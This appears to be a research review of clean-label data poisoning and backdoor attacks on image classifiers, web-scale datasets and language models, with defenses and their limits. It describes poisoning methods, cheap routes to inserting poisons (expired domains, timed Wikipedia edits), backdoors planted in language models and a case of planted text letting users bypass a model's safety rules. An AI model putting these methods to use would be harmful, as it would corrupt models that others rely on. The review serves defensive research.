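Sleeper Agent is less reliable when the attacker must make smaller changes to the images or doesn't know the victim's architecture. Lowering the limit on pixel changes to an ε of 8 cut the success rate to 37%. Poisons made on a ResNet-18 worked about 30% of the time on other architectures, and making them with several kinds of network raised this to between 54% and 58%. Souri and colleagues also report that results vary widely between pairs of classes, partly because a large object can dominate the picture even when the trigger is present.

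### Whether people can spot the poisons

The case for clean-label attacks depends on people missing the poisons when they check the data, but few researchers had tested this on people outside their own teams. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) recruited 48 professionals from three data-labeling companies. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack, and had three annotators inspect each set. The annotators saw every image with its label and judged whether it was clean.

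The professionals caught about 90% of the poisons with wrong labels but missed more than 86% of those in which the attack altered the image and left the label intact. They did little better than chance on these altered images, since flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss 90%.

This supports the premise, but only 15 of the 48 annotators saw poisons with intact labels, because only five of the 16 attacks kept the labels unchanged. All the images were also just 32 pixels wide, which makes clean pictures look blurry and small distortions hard to notice. Zeng and colleagues leave larger images to future work.

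### Filtering the training data

Deep k-NN tries to filter out poisons automatically. It finds each training image's k nearest neighbors in feature space and discards the image if its label differs from the most common label among them. For example, a poisoned frog image whose features closely match an airplane's will have airplanes as neighbors, so the method discards it even though its "frog" label is correct. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) reports that the method caught virtually all poisons from two attacks while discarding few clean images. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that it fails if the poisons outnumber the clean images of the target's class, because the poisons then become each other's neighbors and their label becomes the most common.

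*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) introduced EPIC, a defense that looks for images with outlying gradients. At intervals during training, EPIC picks representative images in each class, assigns every other image to the representative with the most similar gradient, and drops any representative with no other images assigned to it. The idea came from an experiment that searched for the smallest group of poisons that could make an attack work. With gradient matching and from-scratch training, about 8% of the poisons were enough. Their gradients were unlike those of their own class and unlike each other's, so they ended up isolated.

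The most recent comparison comes from Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*. Their defense, also called SAGE, needs a few images that an expert has already verified, including some poisons. On CIFAR-10 they use 22, made up of two clean images per class and two poisons. A network trained on a separate dataset turns every image into features, and SAGE gives each unverified image i the score

ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sᵢⱼ)

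where

- j runs over the verified images, and gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image;
- sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the features of images i and j;
- τ sets how strongly the most similar images dominate.

The score is thus a weighted share of poisons among the verified images, and SAGE discards any image that scores 0.5 or more. Han and colleagues used 500 poisons and 20 trials for each triggerless attack. Without a defense, feature collision succeeded in only 15% to 35% of trials, depending on ε, while bullseye polytope succeeded in 95% to 100% and gradient matching in 75% to 100%. For gradient matching at an ε of 16, the defenses compare as follows:

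| Defense | Attack success | Test accuracy | Images discarded, of 50,000 | Poisons among them, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 94.9% | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE | 5% | 89.9% | 897 | 480 |
| EPIC | 5% | 87.9% | 20,174 | 60 |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 90.1% | 225 | 39 |

SAGE and EPIC are equally effective here, but EPIC discards 40% of the dataset. Deep k-NN missed more than 90% of the poisons, yet the attack succeeded in only two of 20 trials, compared with one for SAGE. If only about 8% of the poisons matter, as Yang and colleagues found for EPIC, removing the right 40 poisons would be enough to stop the attack.

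Deep k-NN discarded less than 0.5% of the images, which can hardly account for an accuracy loss of almost five percentage points. The defended networks probably trained under somewhat different conditions from the undefended one, and this may itself have weakened the attack. The comparison between defenses is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the drop from 95%.

Backdoors proved harder to remove. Han and colleagues tested SAGE against four clean-label backdoor attacks, and it reduced their success rates from about 90% to 94% without a defense to 13% to 46%. A rival method, FLARE, reduced all four to about 10% or less, but the resulting classifiers were right only about half the time. None of the four attacks uses a hidden trigger, so the comparison does not cover Sleeper Agent. In Souri and colleagues' own tests of Sleeper Agent, spectral signatures left its success rate at 37%,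 and differentially private training reduced it to 13% but lowered accuracy from 92% to 70%.

### Finding the first poisons, and attackers who adapt

SAGE's weakest point in practice may be that it requires two verified poisons. When 1% of the images are poisons, an expert who recognizes every one would need to inspect about 200 images to find two. Annotators as fallible as those in Zeng and colleagues' study, who wrongly flagged 9% of clean images, would need to inspect about 1,400 and would wrongly flag more than 120 clean ones in the process. Han and colleagues expect forensic experts to verify the images, and did not test what happens when a poison is mistakenly verified as clean.

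They also did not test SAGE against an attacker who knows about it. They argue that such an attacker would not know which images the defender will verify and might not have the network that computes the features. But they concede that neither obstacle would stop an attacker from making the poisons less alike, so that the defender could learn little about the rest from two known examples. This might weaken each poison, but nobody has measured by how much. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, call for testing defenses against adaptive attackers, because many filters work well on a fixed, reused patch but poorly when the trigger varies from image to image.

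### A guarantee by majority vote

One kind of defense works regardless of what the attacker knows. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into many parts, trains a separate network on each, and has the networks vote on every test image. A fixed rule, such as one based on the sum of an image's pixel values, assigns each training image to a part, so an inserted poisoned image enters only one part and can change at most one vote.

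Suppose 90 networks vote 60 to 30 for the correct class. Fourteen inserted poisons can switch at most 14 votes, so the correct class still wins 46 to 44. A fifteenth could produce a tie, which the method breaks using a fixed order of the classes. Altering an image already in the dataset counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered image may move to a different part. The guarantee therefore covers only seven poisons when the attack alters existing images.

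According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool networks trained on clean data. The defense lowers accuracy because each network learns from a small fraction of the data. The guarantee is also modest on all but the simplest images. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST's handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Attackers in the benchmark may alter 500 CIFAR-10 images.

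*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture about the limits of any defense is right, partitioned voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection. In that case, a better voting method may not help much, and much larger guarantees would have to come from networks that can learn a task from fewer examples.

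## Web-scale data and language models, 2021 to 2026

Clean-label attacks are useful only if someone checks the labels. That is a fair assumption for ImageNet, which people labeled by hand. But many of the largest models now train on images and text scraped from the web, and nobody inspects most of it. An attacker who expects no inspection can use wrong labels, which take less work and usually have a stronger effect.

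### Wrong captions in unchecked data

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested this on CLIP, a method for training on captioned images. CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It trains one network on images and another on text, so that an image and its own caption get similar features while an image and an unrelated caption do not. To classify an image x, the user writes a short description tᵢ of each possible class and picks

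argmax over i of f(x) · g(tᵢ)

where f(x) stands for the image's features and g(tᵢ) for the description's.

The attack adds the target input to the training data with captions that describe the attacker's class. For example, a picture of a dog might appear several times, each time with a different caption about basketball. The captions vary because training could fit a single image-caption pair by changing the caption's features instead of the image's. When many captions share one image, it is easier to change the image's features than those of every caption.

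On Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images, an attack with three poisoned examples succeeded 40% of the time on a 1,000-class task. A backdoor attack needed about 300 poisoned examples, or 0.01% of the data, to succeed 50% of the time. With 300 poisoned examples, the backdoor was about as strong in a dataset of 3 million examples as in one of 50,000.

Carlini and Terzis contrast these figures with the roughly 1% that earlier clean-label attacks needed. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because gradient matching had already worked on ImageNet with 0.05%, and CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in more than its labels. Even so, three images in 3 million is only 1/500 of 0.05%.

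### Buying a piece of the dataset

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker can get examples into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an outsider could do it in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, is published as a list of web addresses and captions, so users must download the pictures themselves. If a website's owner lets the domain name expire, someone else can buy it and put a different picture at the old address.

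Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 a year. They bought some expired domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Developers train models on snapshots of Wikipedia, which the site makes twice a month by copying its articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the snapshot keeps the edit even though editors usually undo vandalism within minutes.

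The buyer of a domain controls the image but not its caption, which stays in the published list. This is a clean-label setting under NIST's definition, but the poisoned images need not match their captions. The attacker can buy domains hosting images whose captions already mention the desired class, then replace those images with whatever suits the attack. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, changed the target input's class as intended in 60% of cases, though they tried only ten classes.

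As a defense, they recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Six of the datasets they studied now support such checks. But resizing or re-encoding a picture also changes its hash. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's images had changed since its release the previous year. A strict check would discard all of them, although the team found nothing malicious in the thousands of domains it sampled.

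### Filters bring back the need for plausible poisons

Few web datasets are entirely uncurated, which limits the reach of Carlini and colleagues' argument that attacks on uncurated datasets do not need to be stealthy. Collectors commonly use a model to score how well each caption fits its image and drop the worst pairs. They do this to remove noise, but it can also remove mislabeled poisons, whose captions fit their images badly. Relatedly, *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) notes that clean pairs in a category resemble one another but not the poisoned pairs.

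Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, tested a filter meant to catch images whose captions don't match. When set to a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of clean pairs, the filter caught 89% of poisons with mismatched captions but only 47% of the poisons from their own attack, whose captions look right.

Nightshade is a free tool that artists can run on their pictures before posting them. If a company scrapes the pictures without permission and trains an image generator on them, the generator should learn to draw the wrong thing for a given word. To make "dog" produce cats, the tool takes a real picture of a dog with a fitting caption and solves

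minimize over δ: ‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(‖δ‖ − p, 0)

where

- x is the dog picture and δ the change to it;
- a is a picture of a cat that an image generator has drawn;
- F gives a picture's features in the generator;
- ‖δ‖ estimates how visible the change is to a person, p is the visibility allowed, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it.

This attack is feature collision with a caption in place of a class label. It uses generated images of cats because real photographs of cats vary so much that their effects on training partly cancel out. A generator's typical cats all shift the model in the same direction.

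Shan and colleagues used Nightshade to attack four image generators, including Stable Diffusion XL. With 50 poisoned images targeting a word, 70% to 80% of the pictures generated for it failed to show what the word means, compared with less than 8% without poisoning. With 200 poisoned images, more than 84% failed. An attack using ordinary pictures with mismatched captions needed about 750 to reach 85%. Nightshade probably needs fewer because its poisoned images are more consistent, since their correct captions serve only to avoid detection.

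The small number of poisons needed depends on the setup. Three of the four generators had already finished their main training and were learning from only 100,000 new images, so 100 poisons made up 0.1% of the new data. An attack on the fourth, which was trained from scratch, needed poisons equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the targeted word. The other three had seen an average of 986,000 related images per word. If the same ratio held, poisoning one of them from the start would take about 20,000 images per word.

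Artists downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the first five days, and countermeasures followed. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a network that learns to reconstruct alterations like Nightshade's and subtract them from the picture. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that general-purpose image models can also defeat such protections. If a company can clean a picture and train on it, this defeats Shan and colleagues' argument that detection would also serve artists because the company would leave their pictures out.

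### Attacks outside research

There appears to be no recorded malicious clean-label attack outside research. Carlini and colleagues searched Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M for domains that had new owners and now served different pictures. They found one, which its new owner was using to show advertisements. Nightshade is in public use, but artists apply it to their own work to protect it.

Cruder poisoning attacks have happened. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) mentions attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report, describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules. The report does not describe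 the text as clean-label. The lack of known clean-label cases is only weak reassurance, because a successful attack of that kind would be hard to notice.

### What replaces the label in text

"Clean-label" means much the same for text classifiers as for images. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a hate-speech detector. In a mislabeled attack, the attacker adds the trigger to hateful posts and relabels them as harmless, and a reader would notice the wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to posts that are already harmless.

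Instruction tuning trains a language model on requests paired with good responses. These examples have no class labels, so the equivalent of a correct label is a response that fits the request. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of ordinary documents. This data has no pairs, so a poison passes as clean if it looks like ordinary text.

Wallace and colleagues' attack illustrates that hiding the trigger is separate from keeping the label correct. They wanted a movie-review classifier to judge any sentence mentioning a certain James Bond film as positive, using poisons that never mention the film. A search procedure chose each poison's words by estimating how training on it would change the model's answers about the film. With 50 poisons among about 67,000 training examples, the classifier misjudged 49% of negative sentences about the film, compared with 100% when the poisons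 named it. Accuracy on other reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The poisons are hard to find by searching for the film's title, but they are not clearly clean-label, because they are garbled and often sound negative yet are labeled "positive". A filter that ranked examples by how unnatural their language was still found only 18 of the 50 poisons in the top 622 examples, because many genuine reviews are also oddly written. Ranking examples by their closeness in feature space to misclassified sentences about the film found 42, but a person would have to inspect 1,555 examples and already know the trigger phrase. Stopping training early also weakened the attack, but it reduced accuracy somewhat.

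The same method worked less well on models that write text. With 150 poisoned training examples, a language model wrote negatively about the iPhone in nearly 20% of samples.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan and colleagues found that mislabeled poisons were more effective than correctly labeled ones. The reason is probably the one Turner and colleagues gave for images, that a model can learn a correct label from the example's content and so relies less on the trigger.

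Kirci and Gursoy apply Turner and colleagues' remedy to text by choosing which examples to poison. The attacker trains a stand-in classifier and adds the trigger to the examples of the desired class that have the lowest predicted probability of belonging to it. In tests with four kinds of trigger, three datasets and four types of model, this raised the success rate well above that of random selection, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. However, annotators are also most likely to have mislabeled these low-probability examples, so some of the poisons may look mislabeled to a careful reader even though the attacker didn't change any labels.

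### How many documents it takes

Souly and colleagues (2025) studied poisoning in pretraining and, according to Banerjee and Aarne's summary, found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on far more text, so the number of poisons mattered more than their share of the data. Carlini and Terzis had seen a similar pattern with backdoors that used 300 poisoned images.

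However, Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents contained visible gibberish, which a person would notice at once. Their result is about how many poisoned documents an attack needs, and gives no evidence that 250 natural-looking ones would work as well.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model can pick up a trait by training on another model's output, even though the data looks normal and is unrelated to the trait. For example, a model can pick up a preference for owls from strings of numbers. The trait transfers only when both models come from the same base model.

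### Filters for language data

General-purpose filters did poorly in a September 2026 test against poisoned examples whose responses fit their prompts. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied companies that train models on examples contributed by users. Their attack makes the finished model more likely to reveal other users' questions, rather than planting a backdoor. In one model, 50 poisoned examples let an attacker recover 8.8% of the questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

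Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisons with 5,040 harmless mathematics examples and tried to filter the poisons out. They applied three anomaly detectors to the requests, the responses and both together, and also asked a language model to judge each example. They write that most of the ten configurations found no poisons, but their results table shows this for five. The best configuration caught 39% of the poisons, but nearly two thirds of the examples it flagged were harmless. Another caught 40%, but 98% of the examples it flagged were harmless. Anomaly detectors flag unusual text, and these poisons read like ordinary exercises.

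Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, likewise found that poisoned instruction data survived the dataset filters they tested.

Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much poisoned text an attacker would have to supply if pretraining data were filtered. They assume a model trained on 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and take Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents to be about 287,000 tokens. If the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to supply 1,000 times as many, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.0003% of the training data. If it catches 99%, 29 million tokens are enough.

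The calculation assumes that every poison is equally likely to get past the filter. In practice, 250,000 documents with the same trigger would be easier to notice than 250. But the calculation also assumes that the filter never removes harmless text, which favors the defender. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of clean text would discard a trillion tokens, about 3,500 times the amount of poison. Banerjee and Aarne list reducing false positives as one of the main open problems, since many filters that do well in small tests discard too much at this scale.

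Banerjee and Aarne also call for better data attribution, which traces a model's behavior to the training examples behind it. Koh and Liang's influence functions were originally meant for this. Banerjee and Aarne think it may be easier to find the source of a specific behavior, such as writing insecure code, than to filter out every possible poison, because there may be few catastrophic behaviors to trace. But the defender must first know which behavior to look for, and a backdoored model doesn't show it until someone uses the trigger.
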